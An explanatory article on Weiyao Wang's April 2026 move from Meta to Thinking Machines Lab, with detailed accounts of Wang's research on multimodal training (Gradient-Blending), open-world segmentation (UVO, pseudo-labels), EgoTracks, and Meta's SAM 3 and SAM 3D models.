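# Weiyao Wang's move from Meta to Thinking Machines Lab

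## What happened in April 2026

In April 2026 the engineer Weiyao Wang left Meta after eight years working on machine perception to join Thinking Machines Lab. At Meta, Wang had been a core contributor to SAM 3D, a 2025 model that reconstructs an object's shape, texture and position from one photograph. Thinking Machines Lab is a much younger AI company in San Francisco, led by Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer of OpenAI.

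Little else about the move is public. Wang's published research and the recent history of the two companies are much better documented, and they help explain why one engineer's change of job drew notice.

### Perception, modalities and masks

Machine perception is the part of AI that tries to work out from raw sensor readings what objects are present, where they are, how they move and what shape they have. Most of Wang's work was in computer vision, which deals with pictures and video. A digital photograph is a grid of coloured dots, or pixels, so a program has to infer where a cup ends and the table begins, and what shape the cup's far side has.

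A multimodal model handles several *modalities*, or kinds of input and output, such as text, images, sound and video. These come in different forms. Text is a string of characters, an image is a grid, and a sound recording is a long series of readings, perhaps 16,000 per second. Builders usually have to convert them all into lists of numbers in a common format before one network can process them together. Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released about three months after Wang's move, works this way. According to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), it takes in text, images and audio and answers in text.

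Segmentation requires more detailed output than recognition does. A program that recognises a cup may output only the word "cup", and one that detects the cup draws a box around it. A program that segments the picture decides which object each pixel belongs to. The pixels that belong to one object make up that object's *mask*. For a photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, the cup's mask amounts to a million yes-or-no answers, including a "no" for each pixel where a spoon crosses in front of the cup. Other programs can use masks as input. To reconstruct the cup with SAM 3D, a user supplies the photograph and the cup's mask, which identifies the object to reconstruct, as Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAM 3D*.

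Wang worked for several years before SAM 3D on *open-world* segmentation, in which a system has to find objects of kinds that nobody labelled in its training pictures. Many segmentation systems learn from pictures labelled with a fixed list of object types, such as cars and dogs, and tend to overlook anything else.

### Wang's record up to the move

Wang reports on a personal homepage having earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science from Duke University, with professors Rong Ge and Robert Calderbank as advisers. Wang then worked at Facebook, as Meta was called at the time, first as an engineer in two groups, Applied Machine Learning and Facebook AI Applied Research, and then as a research engineer at Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), the company's basic research laboratory. The homepage doesn't give dates for these jobs. Counting back eight years from April 2026 puts the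 start at Facebook in 2018, which fits with Wang's first paper with Facebook colleagues coming out in 2019.

As of October 2025, dblp, a free online bibliography of computer science, listed five researchers named Weiyao Wang and told them apart by number. Four have ties to Johns Hopkins University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the University of Tokyo and Amazon Robotics. The right entry for those publications is *Weiyao Wang 0001*, which has Facebook AI and Duke as affiliations. It includes a 2019 paper with Rong Ge, Wang's adviser at Duke, and the projects announced on Wang's homepage, among them SiLK, EgoTracks and ICON.

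SAM 3D is missing from that version of the entry, so Wang can be linked to it only through the co-authors. The SAM 3D paper, by Chen and colleagues, lists seven core contributors alphabetically and gives them equal credit. Six of the seven, including Wang, had already published a paper together in 2025 on how hands handle objects. Matt Feiszli, one of the SAM 3D project's leaders, had been a co-author of Wang's since 2019. The SAM 3D contributor is therefore very unlikely to be a different Weiyao Wang. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, is another person.

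The entry lists fourteen conference and workshop papers from 2019 to 2025. The earliest include the paper with Ge, on the mathematics of optimisation, and another from the same year that describes an attack that extracts private information from systems trained by trial and error. After that, the papers focus on perception. Wang and colleagues studied how to train one network on several modalities, then how to segment unfamiliar objects in video and still pictures. By 2023 and 2024 the work had moved towards space and motion, such as tracking an object through footage from a wearable camera or working out where a camera was when it took each picture. Some of the 2025 papers combine vision with language models.

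SAM 3D continued the turn towards three dimensions. A version by Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) appeared in the proceedings of CVPR 2026, one of the main computer-vision conferences. A publication record like this is good evidence of what Wang knows about, but it is hard to tell from it who did what, because seven people share equal credit for SAM 3D and the author list doesn't show how they divided the work.

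### The two companies in April 2026

Meta had reorganised its AI work the summer before. In a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained at the end of June 2025, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence means AI that would outdo people at nearly every mental task. The division combined FAIR, the company's other AI teams and a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Zuckerberg chose Alexandr Wang to lead it, who had previously headed Scale AI, a company that labels training data. The merger probably explains why Weiyao Wang's homepage lists FAIR as an employer while the SAM 3D paper lists Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yann LeCun, the best-known scientist in Meta's AI research, left after twelve years, which The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) treats as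 part of the same restructuring.

On 8 April 2026, the month Weiyao Wang moved, the division released Muse Spark, a model intended for Meta's chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, calls it the division's first model. That can be true only of general-purpose models, since SAM 3D had appeared under the division's name in 2025. The SAM 3D team had promised to publish its code and its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. But Muse Spark was closed, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a turn away from Meta's earlier open-source strategy. By September, though, Meta had launched a new family of open-source models, according to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

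Sources differ on when Thinking Machines Lab was founded. Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and founded the company late that year, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. The public announcement came on 18 February 2025, when Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, described a leadership team full of Murati's former OpenAI colleagues. Fortune (2026) uses the February date for the founding. The company's plans already included multimodal models when it was announced, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025).

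Fourteen months later the company had a product, Tinker, but had not released a model of its own. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples chosen for a particular purpose. A customer writes a short program as if for a single processor, and the service spreads the work over many graphics chips. It became generally available on 12 December 2025, and the models customers could train with it included Kimi K2, from the Chinese lab Moonshot (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company's own models came after Wang's move. In May 2026 it released a research preview of a system that listens, watches and speaks in real time, and on 15 July it released Inkling. Investors had already valued the company at $12 billion by January (Kahn and Goldman, 2026).

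### What is not public

Neither Meta nor Thinking Machines Lab appears to have issued a statement about Wang. Wang's homepage still lists Meta as the employer, but its newest item dates from February 2024 and it doesn't mention SAM 3D, so it isn't evidence against the move. The record gives only the month of the move. A post on LinkedIn or X, where engineers often announce new jobs, may provide an exact date and more detail.

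Wang's role at Thinking Machines Lab is not public either, but it is probably in perception. The company's job advertisement *Research, Vision Expertise* (2026), dated 7 March 2026, described its approach as "multimodal-first" and sought people to advance visual perception and multimodal learning. Wang's publications match that description closely. However, so do those of many other vision researchers, and companies often hire people for work they never advertised. The match does not establish Wang's title, team or project.

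The company's later releases do not show what Wang worked on there. *Interaction Models*, the account of its research preview, is signed only with the company name, and the Inkling model card lists no contributors. The company trained the preview model from scratch and published the account on 11 May 2026, less than six weeks after the earliest day in April on which Wang could have arrived, so Wang can hardly have shaped much of it. Wang could more plausibly have contributed to Inkling, which came out in July and accepts images, but nothing on record shows this.

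Wang's pay is not public, and no statement of Wang's reasons for leaving has come to light. Meta's reorganisation and the closed release of Muse Spark preceded or coincided with the move, but the timing alone does not show that either caused it.

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had moved in the opposite direction, to Meta. According to The Decoder, a company spokesperson confirmed his departure and attributed it to personal reasons, and the press reported a pay figure that Meta called "ridiculous", so outsiders could at least debate the terms. Wang's last title on the public record, by contrast, was research engineer, and companies seldom comment on staff at that level.

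### Why one engineer's move was news

Wang's move stood out because the press was already covering hiring between the two companies. On 21 April 2026, The Next Web reported that Meta had hired five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, after Murati had turned down a reported offer for the whole company. Kahn and Goldman wrote that three members of the founding team had also returned to OpenAI within days in January. Readers of the technology press that spring would mostly have seen reports of people leaving Thinking Machines Lab, whereas Wang was joining it from Meta.

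Wang's move from Meta had some precedent. On its website, Thinking Machines Lab says its staff helped create PyTorch, Fairseq and Segment Anything, all of which began at Meta. PyTorch is a widely used software library for building neural networks, and Fairseq is a toolkit for training language models. Segment Anything is the 2023 segmentation model that the "SAM" in SAM 3D refers to. The company does not say how many people worked on these projects or whether they came directly from Meta, but its statement suggests that someone there had already worked on the Segment Anything family of models when Wang joined.

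The hiring continued after April. Luke Metz, who had left Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI earlier in the year, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in August, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026). Two weeks later, Albergotti reported that Tulloch was leaving Meta.

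## Wang's earlier research: combining senses and finding unnamed objects

Several of Wang's papers before SAM 3D deal with how to train a single network on pictures and sound together, or how to get a program to outline an object it has no name for. These papers came out between 2019 and 2023, and their models are now dated, but both problems are still relevant. Thinking Machines Lab was advertising for people to work on multimodal learning the month before Wang's move, and Meta's Segment Anything models tackle a version of the second problem.

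### When sound makes a video network worse

Suppose two versions of a network have to name the action in a ten-second clip, such as clapping or unloading a truck. One receives only the pictures, and the other also receives the soundtrack. The second should do at least as well as the first, because it has more information and its final layers could learn to ignore the sound if it were useless.

In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2019), Wang, Tran and Feiszli found the opposite. They used Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips showing 400 kinds of human action. On clips outside the training set, the video-only network named the right action 72.6% of the time. The network with sound scored between 71.4% and 71.7%, depending on the table in the paper. Adding a third input, optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next,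 lowered the score to 70.0%. These losses are small, but all four combinations of sound, video and flow did worse than their best single input.

The cause was overfitting, which means learning details of the training examples that don't hold for new ones. The network with sound scored 95.6% on its training clips, against 90.0% for the video-only network, so adding sound had helped only on clips used in training. A network given only sound had largely memorised the soundtracks, scoring 85.9% on its training clips and 19.7% on new ones.

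Wang and colleagues give two reasons. A network for both sound and video has nearly twice as many parameters as one for video alone, so it can memorise more. The parts that handle sound and video also overfit at different speeds, so the right amount of training for one is wrong for the other. The usual remedies helped little. With dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, the combined network scored only 0.3 points above video alone. Stopping the training early reduced the overfitting but left the video part undertrained.

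### Gradient-Blending

The remedy in the 2019 paper starts from a way of measuring the problem, the *overfitting-to-generalisation ratio*. A network's loss is a number for how far its predictions are from the right answers, and training pushes it down. Between two points in training, the loss on held-back clips falls by some amount G, which is real progress. The loss on the training clips usually falls further, and the excess is O. The ratio is then

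OGR = |O / G|

If the training loss falls by 1.0 and the loss on held-back data falls by 0.5, then O and G are both 0.5 and the ratio is 1, meaning that half of the apparent progress was memorisation. A lower ratio is better, although a network that has barely learned anything can also have a low ratio because it has had little chance to overfit. For this reason, and because optimising over a whole training run would take too much computation, Wang and colleagues minimise the ratio one small training step at a time.

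They attach three classifiers to the network, one for sound, one for pictures and one for the two combined. Each classifier has its own loss and therefore its own gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters. Training follows a weighted sum of the three gradients. The best weights come out of a short derivation:

1. For a small step, the effects add up. Gradient *k*, with weight w_k, contributes w_k G_k to generalisation and w_k O_k to overfitting.
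2. Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. One can therefore fix the total generalisation, Σ w_k G_k, at 1 and make the overfitting as small as possible.
3. The quantity to minimise is the expected square of the total overfitting. If the gradients' overfitting is uncorrelated, the cross terms average out to zero, which leaves Σ w_k² O_k².
4. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives 2 w_k O_k² = λ G_k. So w_k is proportional to G_k / O_k², and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

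The paper's algorithm uses the same formula. The G squared in the last line of the printed proof is a slip, because it contradicts the equation a few lines earlier. The third of the four steps is the most open to doubt, since sound and pictures from the same clips might well overfit together. The authors report that the cross terms were often small in informal experiments, and they give a longer formula for cases where those terms are not small.

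As an invented example, suppose sound has G = 0.2 and O = 0.4, video has 0.5 and 0.5, and the combined classifier has 0.4 and 0.8. Then G/O² is 1.25 for sound, 2 for video and 0.625 for the combination. Dividing each by their sum, 3.875, gives weights of about 0.32, 0.52 and 0.16. Sound and the combination both have an O/G ratio of 2, but the combination's G and O are twice as large, so it gets half the weight and the two contribute equally. The blend's O/G ratio is about 0.82, which is better than video's ratio of 1, because uncorrelated errors partly cancel.

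The team trained each version of the network for a while, measured G and O on a held-back 8% of the Kinetics training clips, and then trained the full network with the resulting weights. The weights for Kinetics were 0.630 for video, 0.014 for sound and 0.356 for the combination. The sound classifier therefore had very little influence on training, and the soundtrack contributed mainly through the combined classifier.

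With these fixed weights the network reached 74.7% accuracy, about two points above video alone. Recalculating the weights every few passes through the data raised this to 75.8%. Actions with a distinctive sound, such as clapping and laughing, improved most. Unloading a truck was among the actions that improved least.

The advantage shrank as the underlying network got better. With a deeper video network, Gradient-Blending raised the score from 77.8% to 79.1%. When that network had first been trained on a huge collection of loosely labelled videos, the gain was smaller, from 82.5% to 83.3%. On a collection of clips labelled by the sounds in them, the calculated weights were nearly equal, and the method scored 37.8, against 37.7 for giving every classifier the same weight. So the formula matters most where one input overfits much faster than another, and large amounts of pretraining seem to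 provide some of the same benefit.

The paper appeared at the CVPR conference in 2020. By then, others had already adopted the method. Wang and colleagues mention ImVoteNet, a system that combines photographs with 3D scans to detect objects. Gradient-Blending needs a separate branch and loss for each modality, so it can't be applied unchanged to encoder-free models, which feed every modality into one shared network. These models could still learn from different inputs at different rates, which is the problem Gradient-Blending addresses.

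### Four kinds of segmentation

Some of Wang's later papers concern segmentation, where several similar-sounding terms describe different tasks. A street scene, for example, might contain a cyclist, two parked cars, three traffic cones and a small delivery robot on the pavement.

A *closed-world* system works from a fixed list of object types. A common list is the 80 types in COCO, a large set of labelled photographs. A system using this list marks people, bicycles and cars. Cones and delivery robots aren't on the list, so the system will either leave them unmarked or mistake them for something that is.

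An *open-world* system has to mark every separate object, including the cones and the robot, but it doesn't have to name them.

An *open-vocabulary* system marks the objects that a user names. If someone types "traffic cone", it marks the cones, even if nobody labelled a cone in its training pictures, because it has learned from other data how words relate to images. But it won't mark an object the user doesn't think to name, such as a delivery robot.

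*Promptable* describes how the user makes the request. In the first Segment Anything models, the user clicks on the robot or draws a box around it and gets back a mask for that one object. A click works even when the user doesn't know what the object is. SAM 3 is both promptable and open-vocabulary. A user can type "traffic cone", or draw a box around one cone, and get masks for all three cones.

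### Unidentified Video Objects

Testing an open-world system requires pictures in which people have labeled every object, and most collections don't have them. If a program finds a delivery robot that the labels omit, the detection earns no credit and may even count as an error. *Unidentified Video Objects* (Wang, Feiszli and colleagues, 2021) introduced UVO, a collection in which people labeled every object.

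The labellers worked on clips from Kinetics and had no list of object types. They were to mark every object but leave out background such as grass, sky, floors and walls. Under their rules, a barbell that someone is lifting is a separate object, but the shoes on the person's feet are part of the person. A stack of bowling balls is one object until a ball leaves it, and reflections in mirrors don't count. UVO's measurements therefore depend partly on a convention about what an object is, although the convention is reasonable and the labellers applied it consistently.

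Marking every object in a frame and linking it to the same object in other frames took a trained labeller 45 minutes per frame. The team cut this to 11 minutes by having people label only one frame per second. A tracking program carried the masks forwards and backwards through the frames in between, a matching step reconciled the two sets of masks, and labellers corrected the results. The densely labelled test set has three-second excerpts from 1,200 videos, or about 108,000 frames, with an average of 12 objects per video. YouTube-VIS, an earlier collection limited to 40 types of object, averages fewer than two.

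The team found that 57% of UVO's objects fitted none of the 80 types on COCO's list. These included ski poles, pliers, dog leashes and dried seaweed, as well as some objects that the labellers could see clearly but couldn't identify.

Existing models did badly on UVO. The standard score is average recall, the share of real objects matched by at least one of up to 100 masks a model proposes per picture, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of a match. After training on COCO, Mask R-CNN, then a standard segmentation network, scored 49.6% on COCO and 29.7% on UVO. Training it on about 1,200 types of object didn't help, and it scored 28.3%. In another test, the team trained the network on COCO and UVO together but kept only the objects of COCO's types. It then found 49.5% of the UVO objects of those types and 8.9% of the others.

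An older, much cruder method, which merges neighbouring patches of video that look alike and learns nothing from labels, did surprisingly well. It scored about 19.8% on UVO, against 17.2% for a trained video network. The comparison gave the older method an advantage, because Wang and colleagues allowed it to piece an object together from several patches. Still, its results for familiar and unfamiliar objects were much closer together than the trained network's. Grouping by appearance can handle unfamiliar objects but can't recognise what counts as a whole object, while training on masks teaches a network to find whole objects but works less well on unfamiliar ones. The team's next paper tried to combine the two approaches.

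### Pseudo-labels from pairwise affinity

*Open-World Instance Segmentation* (Wang, Feiszli and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that first predicts whether two neighbouring pixels belong to the same object, a narrower task than identifying the objects in an image. The pixels' *pairwise affinity* is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Each pixel has eight neighbours, so the network predicts eight numbers per pixel.

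The network learns this from masks that people have drawn. The right answer is 1 for two neighbouring pixels inside the same mask and 0 if the edge of a mask runs between them. Pairs in which both pixels lie outside every mask are ambiguous, because they may be plain background or may straddle the edge of an object that nobody labelled. The team left those pairs out of the training, and including them lowered average recall on unfamiliar objects by about 15 points.

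The network generalized fairly well. After training only on masks of people, it also found the outlines of zebras, birds, a temple and cooking pans. It did this better than an ordinary edge detector, which traces each of the zebra's stripes. The paper suggests that people make good training material because their clothes and accessories vary so much.

Turning these predictions into new training labels takes three further stages:

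1. A grouping program cuts the picture into small regions wherever affinity is low, then merges regions step by step across the weakest boundaries. This produces many candidate masks, from fragments up to whole objects.
2. Each candidate gets a score, which is the average affinity of the pixels inside it minus the average affinity across its border. A whole zebra scores well because its pixels hold together and its outline is sharp. The front half of a zebra scores worse, because part of its border runs through the middle of the animal.
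3. The program keeps the best one to three candidates per picture, apart from any that largely repeat a mask drawn by a person. These are *pseudo-labels*: the program treats its own guesses as if a person had drawn them.

Wang and colleagues then trained Mask R-CNN on both the human masks and the pseudo-labels, using a single category, "object". They called the result a Generic Grouping Network. To test it, they hid some types of object during training and measured average recall only on those types. The hidden types differ from row to row, so results are comparable only within a row.

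| Types with human masks in training | Mask R-CNN | Grouping alone | Generic Grouping Network | Mask R-CNN with masks for all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only (COCO) | 4.9% | 14.6% | 20.9% | 49.2% |
| 20 types (COCO) | 19.9% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 49.6% |
| 80 types (LVIS) | 16.5% | 17.1% | 20.4% | 36.1% |
| About 1,120 types (LVIS) | 27.3% | 18.4% | 29.1% | 44.2% |

In every row, the network did better than the grouping that supplied its pseudo-labels, so it did more than copy them. With human masks of people only, the method closed about a third of the gap to a network that had human masks for everything. With masks of about 1,120 types of object, it closed about a tenth. Pseudo-labels can partly replace human labels, but they add less when more human labels are available.

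The method can also use extra pictures that have no labels. When the team had it mark up unlabelled photographs and trained on those first, average recall on UVO was 45.3%, compared with 40.1% for plain Mask R-CNN. Adding more unlabelled pictures improved the results further. (The 2021 paper's 29.7% isn't comparable, because the two papers used different software and probably different frames.)

According to dblp, Wang co-authored one more open-world paper in 2023, led by Tarun Kalluri. Its subtitle, *Top-down Learning with Bottom-up Supervision*, describes the same combination of trained networks and grouping.

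### EgoTracks

By then Wang was also working on following objects over time. *EgoTracks* (Tang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) labels 22,028 objects in 5,708 clips from wearable cameras, with an average length of six minutes. Each object goes out of view and comes back about 18 times. Existing trackers struggled, partly because many of them look for an object close to where it last was, which fails when the wearer turns around. The paper also uses the Generic Grouping Network as a detector. The average overlap with the real object was 75.9% when the test picked the right box from the network's proposals, but only 15.2% when a program had to choose the box by appearance. Finding objects had become much easier than recognising the same object again. The paper proposes working out the camera's path and building up a picture of each object from several sides. The next papers on Wang's list turn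 to camera position and 3D, which leads towards SAM 3D. *Ego3DT* (2024), other researchers' system for tracking objects in 3D in first-person video, lists *EgoTracks* among the datasets critical to its work.

### SAM 3 and the present state of segmentation

The best-known segmentation models since then have come from other teams at Meta. SAM 2 (2024) extended the first Segment Anything model from pictures to video. SAM 3, which came out in November 2025, finds every instance of a concept from a short phrase or an example (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025). Wang did not co-author that paper.

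When a user types "traffic cone", SAM 3 has to determine whether the picture contains any cones and where they are. One part of the network uses the whole picture to estimate the probability that it contains a cone. Another estimates how likely each candidate region is to match, assuming there are cones. SAM 3 multiplies the two to get each region's final score. In one test, training on phrases that nearly, but not quite, fit the picture raised the accuracy of SAM 3's yes-or-no answers from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

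Most of the improvement, though, came from labels. The team built a data engine, a loop in which a model generates labels, people accept, reject or correct them, and the model is retrained on the results. One model generated phrases for a picture and another drew masks for each phrase. Checkers then assessed whether each mask was good and whether any instance was missing, and people fixed the failures by hand. The checkers were people at first. The team later used their decisions to train language models that took over much of the checking, which roughly doubled the speed. The human-checked collection has 52 million masks for 4 million different phrases.

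Wang's 2022 method trained directly on its own unchecked predictions. Carion and colleagues removed food and drink from the training data, then added it back with three kinds of labels: unchecked pseudo-labels, labels checked by AI models, and labels checked by humans. The unchecked labels helped a little. The AI-checked labels helped far more, and with enough of them the results matched those from human-checked labels. This suggests that training on a model's own output was sound, but that the 2022 method lacked a good way to filter out mistakes.

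On the team's own test of open-vocabulary segmentation, SAM 3 scored 54.1, against 24.6 for the best earlier system and 72.8 for people. The score combines the quality of the masks with how accurately the model detects whether the object is present. SAM 3 fell further short of people on video, reaching between 57% and 71% of the human score on the same measure across three video collections.

SAM 3 processed each tracked object separately, so it was slow on crowded videos. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), dated 27 March, describes an update that handles up to 16 objects in one pass and doubles the speed, from 16 to 32 frames per second, on videos with a moderate number of objects. According to the model card for Meta's *SAM 3.1*, the update is about seven times as fast with 128 objects and tracks better on six of seven benchmarks.

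In recent papers, other groups mostly build on SAM 3 instead of trying to replace it. *ActiveSAM* (Tran and Shen, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and adds a quick first pass that discards phrases unlikely to apply to a picture. This makes it 7 to 12 times faster than a leading rival when the list of phrases is long. Meta acknowledges that SAM 3 has trouble with specialist terms such as "platelet" without extra training, and that it can't by itself handle a request like "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf".

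In November, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) described another limit in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*. In their example picture, SAM 3 could mark the sofa and the mirror but returned nothing for "shadow". They found that the model had picked up more than its answers showed. After they trained a copy of part of SAM 3, the model responded to phrases like "shadow" and "transparent object", and returned no mask when the picture had no such thing.

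UVO's open-world task still differs from SAM 3's, because SAM 3 needs a request. A language model can supply the requests by looking at a picture and suggesting phrases, and Carion and colleagues got good results from this pairing on questions that require some reasoning. It would probably find the ski poles and the dried seaweed. It is less clear how it would handle the objects that UVO's labellers could outline but not identify. A user can still click on such an object to get a mask, as with the first Segment Anything model, but someone has to notice the object first.

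## SAM 3D: rebuilding an object from one photograph

A mask marks only the part of an object that the camera could see. SAM 3D uses the mask and the photograph to estimate the whole object, including the far side.

### What SAM 3D has to work out

Chen and colleagues write the task as a conditional probability:

p(S, T, R, t, s | I, M)

Here I is the image and M is the mask. S is the object's shape, T its texture (the colours and patterns on its surface), R its rotation, t its position relative to the camera and s its scale. The task needs a probability because a photograph loses information. A small cup close to the camera and a large one further away can cover the same pixels, and a cup with its handle turned away looks like a cup without a handle. Each run of SAM 3D generates one plausible answer, and a run from a different random start may produce a different far side of the object.

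The answers can still be good, because most objects are fairly predictable. Shading and surface patterns give some idea of shape, and recognising the object adds a lot more. Anyone who recognises a chair from the front can guess where its back legs are. Chen and colleagues trace this idea to a 1963 thesis by Lawrence Roberts, who showed that a program could recover an object's shape and position once it had matched the picture to an object it knew. The idea extends to unfamiliar objects because they usually have familiar parts.

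SAM 3D needs a mask before it can start. The mask can come from SAM 3, another program or someone drawing by hand, and Chen and colleagues show examples in which SAM 3D works with masks that are somewhat too big or too small. Because SAM 3D doesn't produce masks itself, it isn't a segmentation model, although its name suggests one. SiliconANGLE's *Meta's new image segmentation models can identify objects and people* (2025) applied that label to both SAM 3 and SAM 3D when Meta released them on 19 November 2025.

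The name SAM 3D covers two models. According to Meta's *Introducing SAM 3D* (2025), SAM 3D Objects reconstructs objects and scenes, while SAM 3D Body estimates people's shape and posture. The paper that lists Wang describes SAM 3D Objects.

### Two networks, one after the other

The first network, the geometry model, has 1.2 billion parameters. It predicts the object's rough shape as a set of occupied cubes, or *voxels*, in a 64 × 64 × 64 grid. At the same time, it estimates the object's rotation, position and scale.

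An image encoder called DINOv2 first converts a close crop of the object and the full photograph, each with its mask, into lists of numbers. The crop provides detail, and the full photograph provides context, such as the table a cup is standing on. A user can also supply a point map, which gives an estimated 3D position for each pixel. The map can come from a phone's laser scanner or from a separate program that estimates it from the photograph.

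Inside the geometry model, one set of parameters predicts shape and another predicts rotation, position and scale. The two parts share information while the model runs, because a rotation means little unless the shape is known. Keeping the parameters separate let the team train one part on data that had labels only for that part.

The second network has 600 million parameters and adds finer geometry and texture to the occupied voxels only. A decoder then turns the result into either a mesh, which is a surface made of small flat polygons, or a set of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs that together look like a solid object.

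### Flow matching

Both networks generate their output by *flow matching*, a method that turns random noise into a finished object in small steps. During training, the program takes a correct answer x₁ from the data and some random noise x₀, and mixes them:

x_τ = τ x₁ + (1 − τ) x₀

The number τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the finished answer. The straight line from the noise to the answer has the direction

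v = x₁ − x₀

The network predicts v from the mixture x_τ, the value of τ, the photograph and the mask. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the true v. The geometry model has one such loss each for shape, rotation, position and scale, and training minimises their weighted sum.

Suppose the right answer is a single number, 0.8, and the noise is −0.4. Then v is 1.2. A quarter of the way along, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. Given −0.1 and the picture, the network should output 1.2.

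When someone uses the model, there is no right answer to mix with the noise. The program starts from noise alone, gets a direction from the network, moves a twenty-fifth of the way, and repeats this until τ = 1. It needs several steps because the same noise could lead to many different objects. The network's best first prediction is an average of them, so going all the way in one step would produce a blurred object. Each step leaves fewer possible objects, and the predictions become more definite.

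This loss has no term specifically for geometry. Chen and colleagues found that extra losses enforcing geometric rules helped when data and computing power were scarce, but mattered less as both grew.

### From synthetic objects to real photographs

Training a network this way requires many photographs paired with the true 3D shapes of the objects in them, and hardly any such pairs existed. The team therefore started with artificial data and moved towards real pictures in stages, much as developers of language models train first on a huge general collection and later on smaller, better-chosen ones.

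*Pretraining* used 2.7 million 3D models of single objects from online and licensed collections. The team rendered each model from 24 viewpoints, which gave about 65 million pictures with the object centred. The network learned from these pictures what objects tend to look like from all sides.

In *mid-training*, the team added clutter by pasting rendered objects into real photographs. This produced 61 million examples in which they still knew the exact 3D shape. In most of these, one pasted object partly hides another, leaving 10% to 90% of it visible, and the network has to reconstruct all of the hidden one. In a third of them, the network reconstructs the object in front, so that it doesn't learn to assume something is always missing. For another set of examples, the team replaced a real object in the photograph with a synthetic one at the same distance and of similar size, to teach the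 network position and scale.

*Post-training* moved to real photographs, with shapes that came from the data engine and from professional artists. The network first trained on these by flow matching. It then went through *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of shapes for the same picture, one that a person preferred and one that the person rejected. Let e be the network's flow-matching error on a shape, and e′ the error of a frozen copy from before this stage. The training pushes down

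Δ = (e − e′ for the preferred shape) − (e − e′ for the rejected shape)

The network thus gets better at producing the preferred shape relative to the rejected one, and the frozen copy is the fixed point of comparison. The team added this stage because people immediately notice a missing leg or a hole in the bottom of a vase, but such faults barely change the flow-matching loss.

The last stage, *distillation*, made the geometry model faster. The network learned to take one long step that lands where two shorter steps would have. Four steps then gave nearly the quality of 25 and ran ten times as fast, which brought the geometry model's part of the work under a second. *Cross-Platform Benchmark of Neural 3D Reconstruction for Autonomous Laboratory Robots* (2026) measured 9 to 12 seconds per object for the complete process on a desktop computer.

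### The data engine

Making a 3D model from a photograph is skilled work. Artists working with the team took from a few minutes for a simple object to more than five hours for a difficult one. Most people can't make such a model at all, but they can pick which of several finished models best matches the picture, and the data engine relies on this ability.

A worker first marks an object in a photograph, which takes about 10 seconds. Several programs then produce candidate shapes, typically eight in all. Some retrieve a similar object from a library, some generate one from a written description, and others, including the current version of SAM 3D, generate one from the picture. The worker compares two candidates at a time, keeping the better one, until only one is left, then judges whether it is good enough to train on. Comparing and judging take about 80 seconds. Finally, a worker turns,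 moves and resizes the chosen shape until it fits a rough 3D view of the scene. This takes another 150 seconds, for a total of about four minutes.

Offering more candidates raises the chance that at least one is usable. Suppose each candidate has a 0.1 probability of being acceptable, independently of the others. All eight fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so the worker finds an acceptable one 57% of the time, compared with 19% for two candidates. Real candidates are not independent, since a mostly hidden object will cause several programs to fail at once, but using different kinds of program should make these shared failures less common.

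For some hard pictures, the team generated fifty candidate shapes and had another model narrow them down before a person chose one, because nobody can compare fifty carefully. This produced a usable shape for 86.8% of the pictures where two candidates had failed. Food made up 36% of the recovered examples, compared with 4% of the earlier successful ones. Training on the recovered examples improved the results only slightly.

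The accepted shapes go into the next round of training, the rejected ones supply the pairs for preference optimisation, and the improved model produces better candidates. At first, most accepted shapes came from other programs, but eventually SAM 3D supplied about 80% of the data. If the model never produces a good shape for some kind of object, though, this loop gives it no example to learn from. The team therefore sent a small share of the hardest cases to artists, sorting the cases by cause of failure, such as transparency or complicated geometry, so that the artists' time went to different gaps.

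The data engine produced about 3.14 million untextured shapes and 100,000 textured ones from almost a million images. At 80 seconds per choice, the untextured shapes alone would have taken about 70,000 hours, not counting failures. The team raised the quality bar as the model improved, and kept only about 500,000 examples for the final fine-tuning run.

### How well it works

To measure the results, the team had artists build 3D models of 1,000 objects, from ski lifts to face masks, using photographs. The main score, F1, compares the surface of the generated shape with the artist's. The test first scales both shapes to fit a cube two units wide and aligns them. It then calculates the share of points on each surface that lie within 0.01 units of the other, and combines the two shares into a score from 0 to 1. The tolerance is half a percent of the cube's width, so even a good reconstruction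 gets a low score.

SAM 3D scored 0.2344, while the best of the six rivals, Hi3DGen, scored 0.1629. In a looser comparison, based on the average distance between the surfaces, SAM 3D's error was less than half the best rival's.

The scores after each stage of training show where the lead came from:

| Training completed | F1 on the artists' objects |
|---|---|
| Single synthetic objects | 0.1349 |
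| + Synthetic objects pasted into photographs | 0.1705 |
| + Fine-tuning on data-engine shapes | 0.2027 |
| + Preference optimisation on data-engine choices | 0.2156 |
| + Fine-tuning on artists' shapes | 0.2331 |
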